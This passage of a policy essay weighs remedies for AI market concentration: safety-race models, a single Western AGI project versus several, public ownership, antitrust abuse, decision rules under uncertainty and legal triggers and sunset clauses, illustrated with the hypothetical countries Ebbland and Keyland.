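Competition could also make AI more dangerous if companies get ahead by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race, and Bova and colleagues later added a windfall clause to the model. In the original model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

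For each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e again measures how much it hates losing. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by x. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

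se / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier. The next table applies the model's formulas to teams that value a rival's success half as much as their own. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest, but capability matters much more when μ is 5.

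| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% risk of disaster | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

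A breakup could be worse for safety than adding a random competitor. When the teams in the race model know everyone's capability, the winner is only as careful as its lead allows, as in the version with a windfall clause. If a court gives three successors the same AI system and similar staff, none has a lead, and the race model predicts almost no safety.

This prediction relies on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, that every precaution slows a team down, and that no government interferes. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one participant objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful. The discussion also included the idea of adding a regulator. If it could enforce the same minimum level of safety on every team, none could get ahead by going below it. The race for the best AI model also hasn't had a single finish line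 so far, since companies that lost the lead have won it back.

### Is one AI project safer than several?

Some people want to avoid the race by merging the leading Western efforts to build AGI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, assesses this idea.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but it would also end some of the competition that now gives them reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products. The effect on competition with China is unclear. Combining American computing power might lengthen the US lead and leave more time to slow down at a dangerous moment, or it might lead China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal American models.

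Having more developers can increase the risk that a model is stolen, and a thief could strip out its safeguards and pass it on. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each year of losing a copy of its model. If three successors each face the same risk independently, the chance that at least one loses a copy is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. But if better security cut each successor's risk to 3 percent, the combined risk would be about 9 percent, lower than the original company's.

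A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought thinks merging projects would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive.

More suppliers also make it harder to stop dangerous customers. If one company refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, that person can try another, just as a Keyland resident with a closed account could after a breakup. If the companies shared a list of banned customers, they would stop more attackers, but anyone wrongly listed would lose access everywhere. They could agree to refuse the same dangerous requests instead of the same people.

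Forethought's very tentative best guess is that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate too much power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose abuses, and the project would work more closely with the US government. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but could later reverse that policy. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that having several projects would remove much of the worry.

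Supporters of a central project have also considered this danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special division to prepare detailed plans for emergencies, including "internal power grabs". Such plans would help only if the people trying to seize power didn't also control the division.

The case against a single project gives less reason to split companies that already compete. Going from one company to two gives customers an alternative and creates an outsider who can expose abuses. If Ebbland split one of its five companies into three, it would add little to either benefit and have two more companies to protect from theft.

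### When the government takes control instead

A government that fears AI companies may want to own part of them, as in the Sanders bill. If the companies weren't dominating anyone, government ownership could create the domination it was meant to prevent.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. If a company worth $1 trillion collapsed, each American's yearly payment from the fund would fall by about $74, so politicians would be under pressure to rescue it. They might also favour large AI companies over start-ups, since the fund would own half of each large company and none of the companies too small for the bill to cover. Ebbland's gap is harmless partly because its leaders can lose, and public ownership could prevent that.

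Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, asks why a government needs to own AI companies in order to regulate them. If the proposed fund's stated purpose is to slow the companies down, investors will value them less, so the fund would never be worth the promised $7 trillion. Cameron adds that the federal government has already bought stakes in as many as thirty companies, and that President Trump said in an October interview that he might do the same with AI companies. A future president who liked such deals could inherit whatever powers Congress gave the fund.

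A regulator can also end up protecting the large companies it supervises from smaller competitors. Suppose a new law makes every AI company spend $50 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports. That would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.5% of its revenue, and a company with $100 million in sales 50%. Exempting small companies would solve most of this problem, though some might then avoid growing past the limit.

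Crandall describes two American examples. In the 1970s, the Federal Communications Commission tried to keep a new company, MCI, out of ordinary long-distance service, until the courts stopped it. The commission also made the three national television networks give up half an hour of evening programming each weekday so that others could use the time. Within a few years the networks supported the rule, because they could all cut back together and advertisers competed harder for the remaining slots.

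### Using breakups against opponents

Governments can use antitrust powers for political ends. In 1972 the Justice Department accused each of the three television networks of trying to monopolize the evening programmes on its own channel. Crandall finds the theory absurd and the timing inexplicable. White House recordings that became public in the 1990s suggest a political motive. In 1971 President Richard Nixon had told an aide to keep the threat of a lawsuit if it would influence the networks' programming more than suing them would. The department had been investigating the networks since the late 1960s, so politics may not have been the only reason for the case.

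Nixon understood that he could influence the networks without carrying out his threat, and domination works the same way. Suppose Ebbland's president could break up any AI company he considered too powerful. A company that refused to help him spy on journalists would have to worry about being broken up, even if he never mentioned it. All five companies might start to do what he wanted, and their customers would have no safe company to switch to.

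To prevent this, the legislature could define in advance what a company must have done, or how much of a market it must control, before anyone can break it up. An independent court would have to agree that the company met that standard. This would slow some justified breakups, but it would give the president much less power to threaten companies with them.

### Which costs would last?

A government can undo some mistakes more easily than others.

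| Cost of an unnecessary remedy | How long it lasts | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing staff, computers and contracts | Temporary | Time to plan the split |
| Repeated training | Until training becomes cheap or the companies merge again | Training together and selling separately |
| Court supervision | Twelve years at AT&T | Fewer restrictions, with an expiry date |
| Cutting corners on safety | As long as the race is close, though a disaster could be permanent | The same minimum standards for everyone |
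| A stolen model | Permanent | Better security before the split |
| Political control of companies | Until voters or courts can end it | Clear legal limits and independent courts |

Companies can often reverse a breakup by merging again. By the end of 2006, four of the seven regional telephone companies created in the 1984 breakup of AT&T were part of a single company, also called AT&T. If Ebbland split an AI company by mistake, it could later let the pieces merge.

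State control can be temporary too if voters can still change the government. In Sweden, a new government closed the union-backed share funds less than a decade after parliament created them. But a government that controlled the country's AI could use it to watch its opponents or shape what voters read, making its own removal less likely. If Ebbland's parliament did give officials votes in AI companies, it could make those votes expire after a few years unless a newly elected parliament renewed them.

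## How should a government choose when the diagnosis is uncertain?

A government may have to act before it knows whether AI has only made some people much richer or has also given them unchecked power over everyone else. It can still compare how much harm each remedy would do if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Over a wide range of probabilities for the two diagnoses, that comparison favours combining payments with modest checks on power that the government can later strengthen or drop. The case for this package is weaker if somebody could make their power permanent before the government learns which diagnosis is right.

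### Comparing the mistakes

Suppose a country looks like Ebbland, but its government suspects the country is turning into Keyland. The government can redistribute income, break up AI companies, or adopt a package of payments, portability rules, outside audits and preparations for a breakup that may never be necessary. The losses in this table are invented. Zero means the government could not have chosen better, and higher numbers are worse.

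| Choice | Loss if the problem is inequality | Loss if the problem is domination |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution only | 0 | 90 |
| Deconcentration only | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed, reversible package | 4 | 15 |

The 90 is much larger than the 20 because people who lose control over AI may never get it back, while companies can merge again after an unnecessary breakup. The package loses 4 under inequality because audits and portability rules cost money, and 15 under domination because the companies keep much of their power until the government goes further.

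If p is the probability that the problem is domination, the expected (average) losses are:

- Redistribution only: 90p
- Deconcentration only: 20(1 − p)
- Package: 4(1 − p) + 15p

Without the package, the government should deconcentrate once 90p is greater than 20(1 − p), which happens when

p > 20 / (20 + 90) ≈ 18 percent

So it should break up the companies even if it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they dominate nobody. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two losses. If the loss from an unnecessary breakup were 60 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 40 percent.

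The government rarely needs to take that gamble if the package is available, because the package has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 5 and 52 percent.

| Probability of domination | Redistribution only | Deconcentration only | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **1.8** | 19.6 | 4.2 |
| 18% | 16.2 | 16.4 | **6.0** |
| 40% | 36.0 | 12.0 | **8.4** |
| 70% | 63.0 | **6.0** | 11.7 |

This result depends heavily on whether the government can go further in time. If it couldn't, the package might lose 60 under domination instead of 15 and would be the best choice only between about 12 and 21 percent.

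The study by Saeri and colleagues is not a good source for p. The experts it surveyed gave "power centralization" an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, which happens to match the threshold above, but people can be dominated without any catastrophe. The definition the experts rated also combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so a government can't use their answers to tell which of the two problems it has.

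### When nobody agrees on the odds

A government can also choose without estimating p by using minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. In the table of losses, the best option always loses 0, so the losses are also the regrets. The largest regret is 90 for redistribution, 20 for deconcentration and 15 for the package, so a government using this rule would pick the package.

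A small change in the numbers can reverse this. If the package lost 25 under domination, minimax regret would favor deconcentration, whose largest regret is 20. The package would still have the lowest expected loss if the probability of domination were between about 6 and 39 percent. At 10 percent, deconcentration would have an expected loss of 18, about three times the package's 6. Minimax regret would still favor deconcentration because the rule doesn't take into account how unlikely the package's worst case is.

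Minimax regret is most useful when people can't agree on even a rough probability. If ministers agree only that p is between 10 and 35 percent, they know enough to choose the package under either set of numbers.

### Is it worse to punish the wrong company?

Many antitrust lawyers would object that the table has the two mistakes the wrong way round. In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued that courts should worry more about punishing harmless companies than about sparing harmful ones. He reasoned that a monopoly that escapes punishment charges high prices, which attract competitors, so the market eventually corrects the court's mistake. But when a court wrongly forbids a useful business practice, it discourages every other company from using it, and no competitor can correct that. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021) applies this argument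 to large digital companies and notes its deep influence on the Supreme Court.

The argument depends on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose a monopoly costs the public 10 a year and a bad precedent costs 5 a year. If competitors end the monopoly after three years and the precedent lasts twenty, the monopoly costs 30 in total and the precedent costs 100, so courts should be lenient. If the monopoly also lasts twenty years, it costs 200, so courts should be strict.

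In *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, the law professor Jonathan Baker (2015) replies that comparing the costs of errors is a neutral method, and that conservatives have combined it with mistaken assumptions. General Motors, Kodak and Xerox did lose their dominance, but only after decades. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels, which found that the cartels lasted more than eight years on average, even though antitrust authorities ended most of them early. Dominant companies can also keep competitors out. Microsoft protected Windows by excluding web browsers and the programming language Java, which might have made it easier to use other operating systems.

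Bad precedents can last a long time too. In 1911 the Supreme Court made it automatically illegal for manufacturers to set minimum retail prices, and it kept that rule until 2007. Baker accepts that the strict antitrust rules of the 1970s probably discouraged some useful practices. Easterbrook acknowledged that the long run "may be a long time coming".

### Does the AI market correct itself?

AI models fit Easterbrook's argument quite well. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that 47 companies were developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks by April 2026, up from 9 at the start of 2024. The price of a model of given quality fell by nearly 80 percent in that time. Developers that offered the best quality for the price usually kept that position for only a few months. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also points to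 rapid entry and argues that existing antitrust law is flexible enough to deal with companies that exclude rivals.

But new developers don't necessarily win many customers. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the market for AI agents. According to PPC Land, it warned that the market would become more concentrated unless regulators act quickly on access to data, interoperability and default settings. BTW Media reports that it would rather use existing EU rules than write new ones. Its opinion doesn't require any company to change.

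The markets for what AI developers have to buy show less sign of correcting themselves. The OECD cites estimates that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Küsters and Kullas find in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* that competition currently works between models but not in the rest of the supply chain. They add that a shortage of electricity is making computing power even harder to get.

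Even fast entry by competitors would correct only some kinds of power. Competitors enter a market because they expect high prices to bring them high profits, so few would appear in Keyland if its company charged low prices. No competitor could enter to challenge a president who controlled the army's AI. Easterbrook's argument is a good reason not to punish an AI developer that is briefly ahead, but it hardly applies to power that doesn't raise prices.

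### When waiting keeps options open

A government that isn't sure could wait until it knows more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision can't be reversed. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result for a piece of land that a country can either preserve or develop. If A and B are what the two choices will turn out to be worth, and E means the average over what might happen, then

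option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Suppose the land would be worth 100 as farmland. As forest, it will turn out to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability. A country that had to decide for good today would keep the forest, because its expected value is 110. If the country can wait until it learns what the forest is worth, it can still clear the land if the answer is 20. It then expects half of 200 plus half of 100, or 150, so the option to decide later is worth 40.

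Option value is never negative, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. But it is zero if the government learns nothing while it waits.

Waiting can also destroy options. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that a government that postpones action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover, but allows warming it can't reverse. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how unrecoverable spending can favor waiting while irreversible damage can favor acting sooner. In his example, ending a source of pollution costs $2 billion. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years the government will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30.

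| How fast the pollution fades | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| 1 percent a year | Act now | $162 million |

If the possible damage is $0 or $40 instead, waiting becomes more attractive in both cases, even though the worst case is worse. The government can still act later if it gets bad news, and it saves the $2 billion if it gets good news. This reasoning fails if the bad news arrives too late for the government to act.

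For AI, the equivalent question is how fast power would fade if no one intervened. A model developer's lead may disappear within months, but a ruler with an automated army might never lose power.

We can add waiting to the table of losses. Suppose the government spends a year making payments and investigating, and then knows which problem it has. If the problem is domination, somebody makes their power permanent during that year with probability k. If nothing else goes wrong, the expected loss from waiting is 90pk. When p is 20 percent, the package has an expected loss of 6.2, so waiting is better only if k is below about 34 percent. When p is 50 percent, k has to be below about 21 percent.

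### Learning while AI spreads

Some effects of AI become visible only once people use it widely, so a government that stopped its spread would also learn less about them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a new technology both by waiting and by scaling it up, but can't scale it back down. The company cares less about the harm, or more about the gains, than the public does. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

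In their model, no rule guarantees the public a better worst-case outcome than the cap, whatever the company secretly knows. The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that society should adopt a risky technology slowly at first and faster later.

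Keyland could have limited how quickly it came to depend on the company's AI. For example, its parliament could have let public offices switch to the AI one region at a time, and kept paper forms everywhere until courts could reopen closed accounts. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator acts in the public's interest and can enforce the limit. A regulator loyal to the president might slow down only the companies that refused to work for him.

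### How to test a remedy

A government that doesn't know which problem it has can ask four questions about each remedy. Does it help under both diagnoses? Can the government undo it? Does it give somebody new power that nobody can check? Does it help the government find out which diagnosis is right?

| Remedy | Helps with inequality? | Helps with domination? | Can the government undo it? | New unchecked power? | What it reveals |
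|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting fund | Yes | No | Yes, but voters will miss the dividend | Little, if a fixed rule sets payments | Profits |
| Voting fund | Yes | Yes, if its managers answer to the public | Votes can expire | Possibly its managers, or whoever appoints them | What company boards know |
| Portability rules | Slightly, through lower prices | Yes, if there is a rival | Yes | No | Whether customers can leave |
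| Outside audits | No | Only if somebody acts on them | Yes | Little, if auditors can't give orders | Who controls the AI |
| Breakup | Slightly | Yes, against a company | Partly, because companies can merge again | Possibly whoever can order it | How customers use a choice |
| Basic income | Yes | Against an employer, but not a sole provider | Legally yes, but recipients may suffer | The payer, if it can cut off individuals | Whether people refuse bad jobs |

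A government should give some answers more weight than others. If a remedy creates unchecked power, the government should fix that before adopting it, because whoever gains the power could stop the government from correcting the mistake. Other weaknesses matter less, since another remedy can make up for them. For example, a package can include audits to show who controls an AI model and a basic income to help people pay their rent.

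Portability rules are a good choice when the diagnosis is uncertain because they cost fairly little and give nobody new power. They also help the government diagnose the problem. If customers try to leave a company and can't, the company may be dominating them. If few try, customers may be happy or unaware of an alternative, so the government should ask them which.

A government could compromise between voting and non-voting funds by creating a public fund whose AI shares gain votes only if a court finds that customers can no longer leave or appeal. Some companies already issue preferred shares that normally have no vote but gain one if the company misses enough dividends. The fund would pay dividends under either diagnosis, without giving its managers a say in companies that dominate nobody.

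A breakup is the hardest of these remedies to try out, but a government can prepare for one in advance. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large US banks have had to file "living wills" that explain how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. AI companies could file similar plans showing which staff, chips and contracts each successor would get and how it would protect its copy of the model. The government could then carry out a necessary breakup faster, which would reduce the package's loss if the problem turned out to be domination.

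Preparation is worth little if the government could never use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, makes the same point about trial projects, which are valuable only if they improve a later decision that the firm is really free to make. A government that closes its old benefits offices while running a trial of an AI system has already committed to that system.

### Changing course as evidence arrives

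A government can also use the thresholds of 5 and 52 percent to decide how to respond to new evidence. Suppose it initially estimates the probability of domination at 10 percent. An audit raises a warning in 80 percent of cases where the problem is domination and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. A warning therefore multiplies the odds of domination by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and a clean audit multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

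| Audit results | Probability of domination | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | Package |
| One clean audit | 2% | Redistribution only |
| One warning | 47% | Package |
| Two warnings | 88% | Deconcentration |

The second warning counts as much as the first only if the auditors reached it independently. If they used the same AI tool or relied on the same documents from the company, the second warning might add almost nothing. After a clean audit, the government should keep auditing even if it drops the rest of the package, because the company may become more powerful later.

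Amodei describes how Anthropic took a staged approach to safety laws. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the most important ones. But if lawmakers waited until the risks were obvious, it might be too late to control them. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could later use the evidence to write better rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived and governments were at least a year behind.

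A law that only provides for collecting evidence lets politicians keep saying they need more. A trigger makes this harder by setting in advance what evidence will start a stronger measure. Anthropic's employment proposals and the House bill on AI tokens already use the unemployment rate as a trigger.

Domination needs a different kind of trigger, since power can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Keyland's company has never closed an account, so a trigger based on the number of closures would never have gone off. The law could instead base the trigger on how many people could move to another provider within a month, how many essential services accept only one company's AI, and whether a court can overturn the company's decisions. For domination by the state, the trigger could depend on whether one official can change whom the army's AI obeys.

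Companies will try to stay just below any fixed threshold. If the threshold were half the market, a company might stop at 49 percent or move some of its customers to a friendly partner. The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with this partly by presuming that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company can try to show otherwise, and regulators can also investigate companies that fall below the thresholds.

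### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

The company shouldn't judge its own power, and the government may not be neutral either. Ministers might ignore a trigger because a public fund owns shares in the company, or invoke it early to punish a company that refused to spy for them. An independent statistics office could publish the figures, and a court could decide whether they meet the legal standard. Opposition parties and groups of customers should be able to ask for a ruling, so that a minister can't prevent one by doing nothing.

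A company could still delay the case for years. To reduce the company's gain from delay, the law could require easily reversible measures, such as stronger portability rules, if the court hasn't ruled within three months. A breakup would have to wait for the ruling.

The trigger also has to go off while the government can still bear the consequences of acting, so a trigger based on dependence should go off well before the dependence is complete. Once a country relied on one company for its banks and hospitals, its leaders might decide not to carry out their threat, much as the Supreme Court struck out a lower court's temporary ban on Standard Oil's interstate trade. A company that expected this would have a reason to make itself indispensable as quickly as possible.

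### What should expire?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes the law easier to undo, because opponents don't need a majority to repeal it. Sunset clauses are useful for new government powers, but they can also remove a check that powerful people dislike.

The United States has put sunsets on both government powers and checks on those in government. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, so the sunset hardly limited those powers. Congress also put a sunset on the 1978 law that created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. It let that law expire in 1999, when many members of both parties thought the prosecutors had too much power. The sunset made it easier to get rid of a flawed check, but Congress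 could have let a good one expire in the same way.

A power for ministers to direct AI companies should expire unless a newly elected parliament renews it. A customer's right to challenge the closure of an account should not expire, because the company could then end it by blocking one renewal vote. Audits could continue indefinitely while their detailed rules expired every few years. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of safety requirements, a company can end up devoting most of its effort to rules that matter very little.

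A sunset that comes too soon can also weaken the measure while it is in force. Pindyck notes that people who expect a policy to end may put off investing in what it requires. An AI company that expected portability rules to expire in a year might build the worst transfer tool the law allowed. With a five-year term, it would have more reason to build one that works, and parliament would have some evidence about whether customers had used it.
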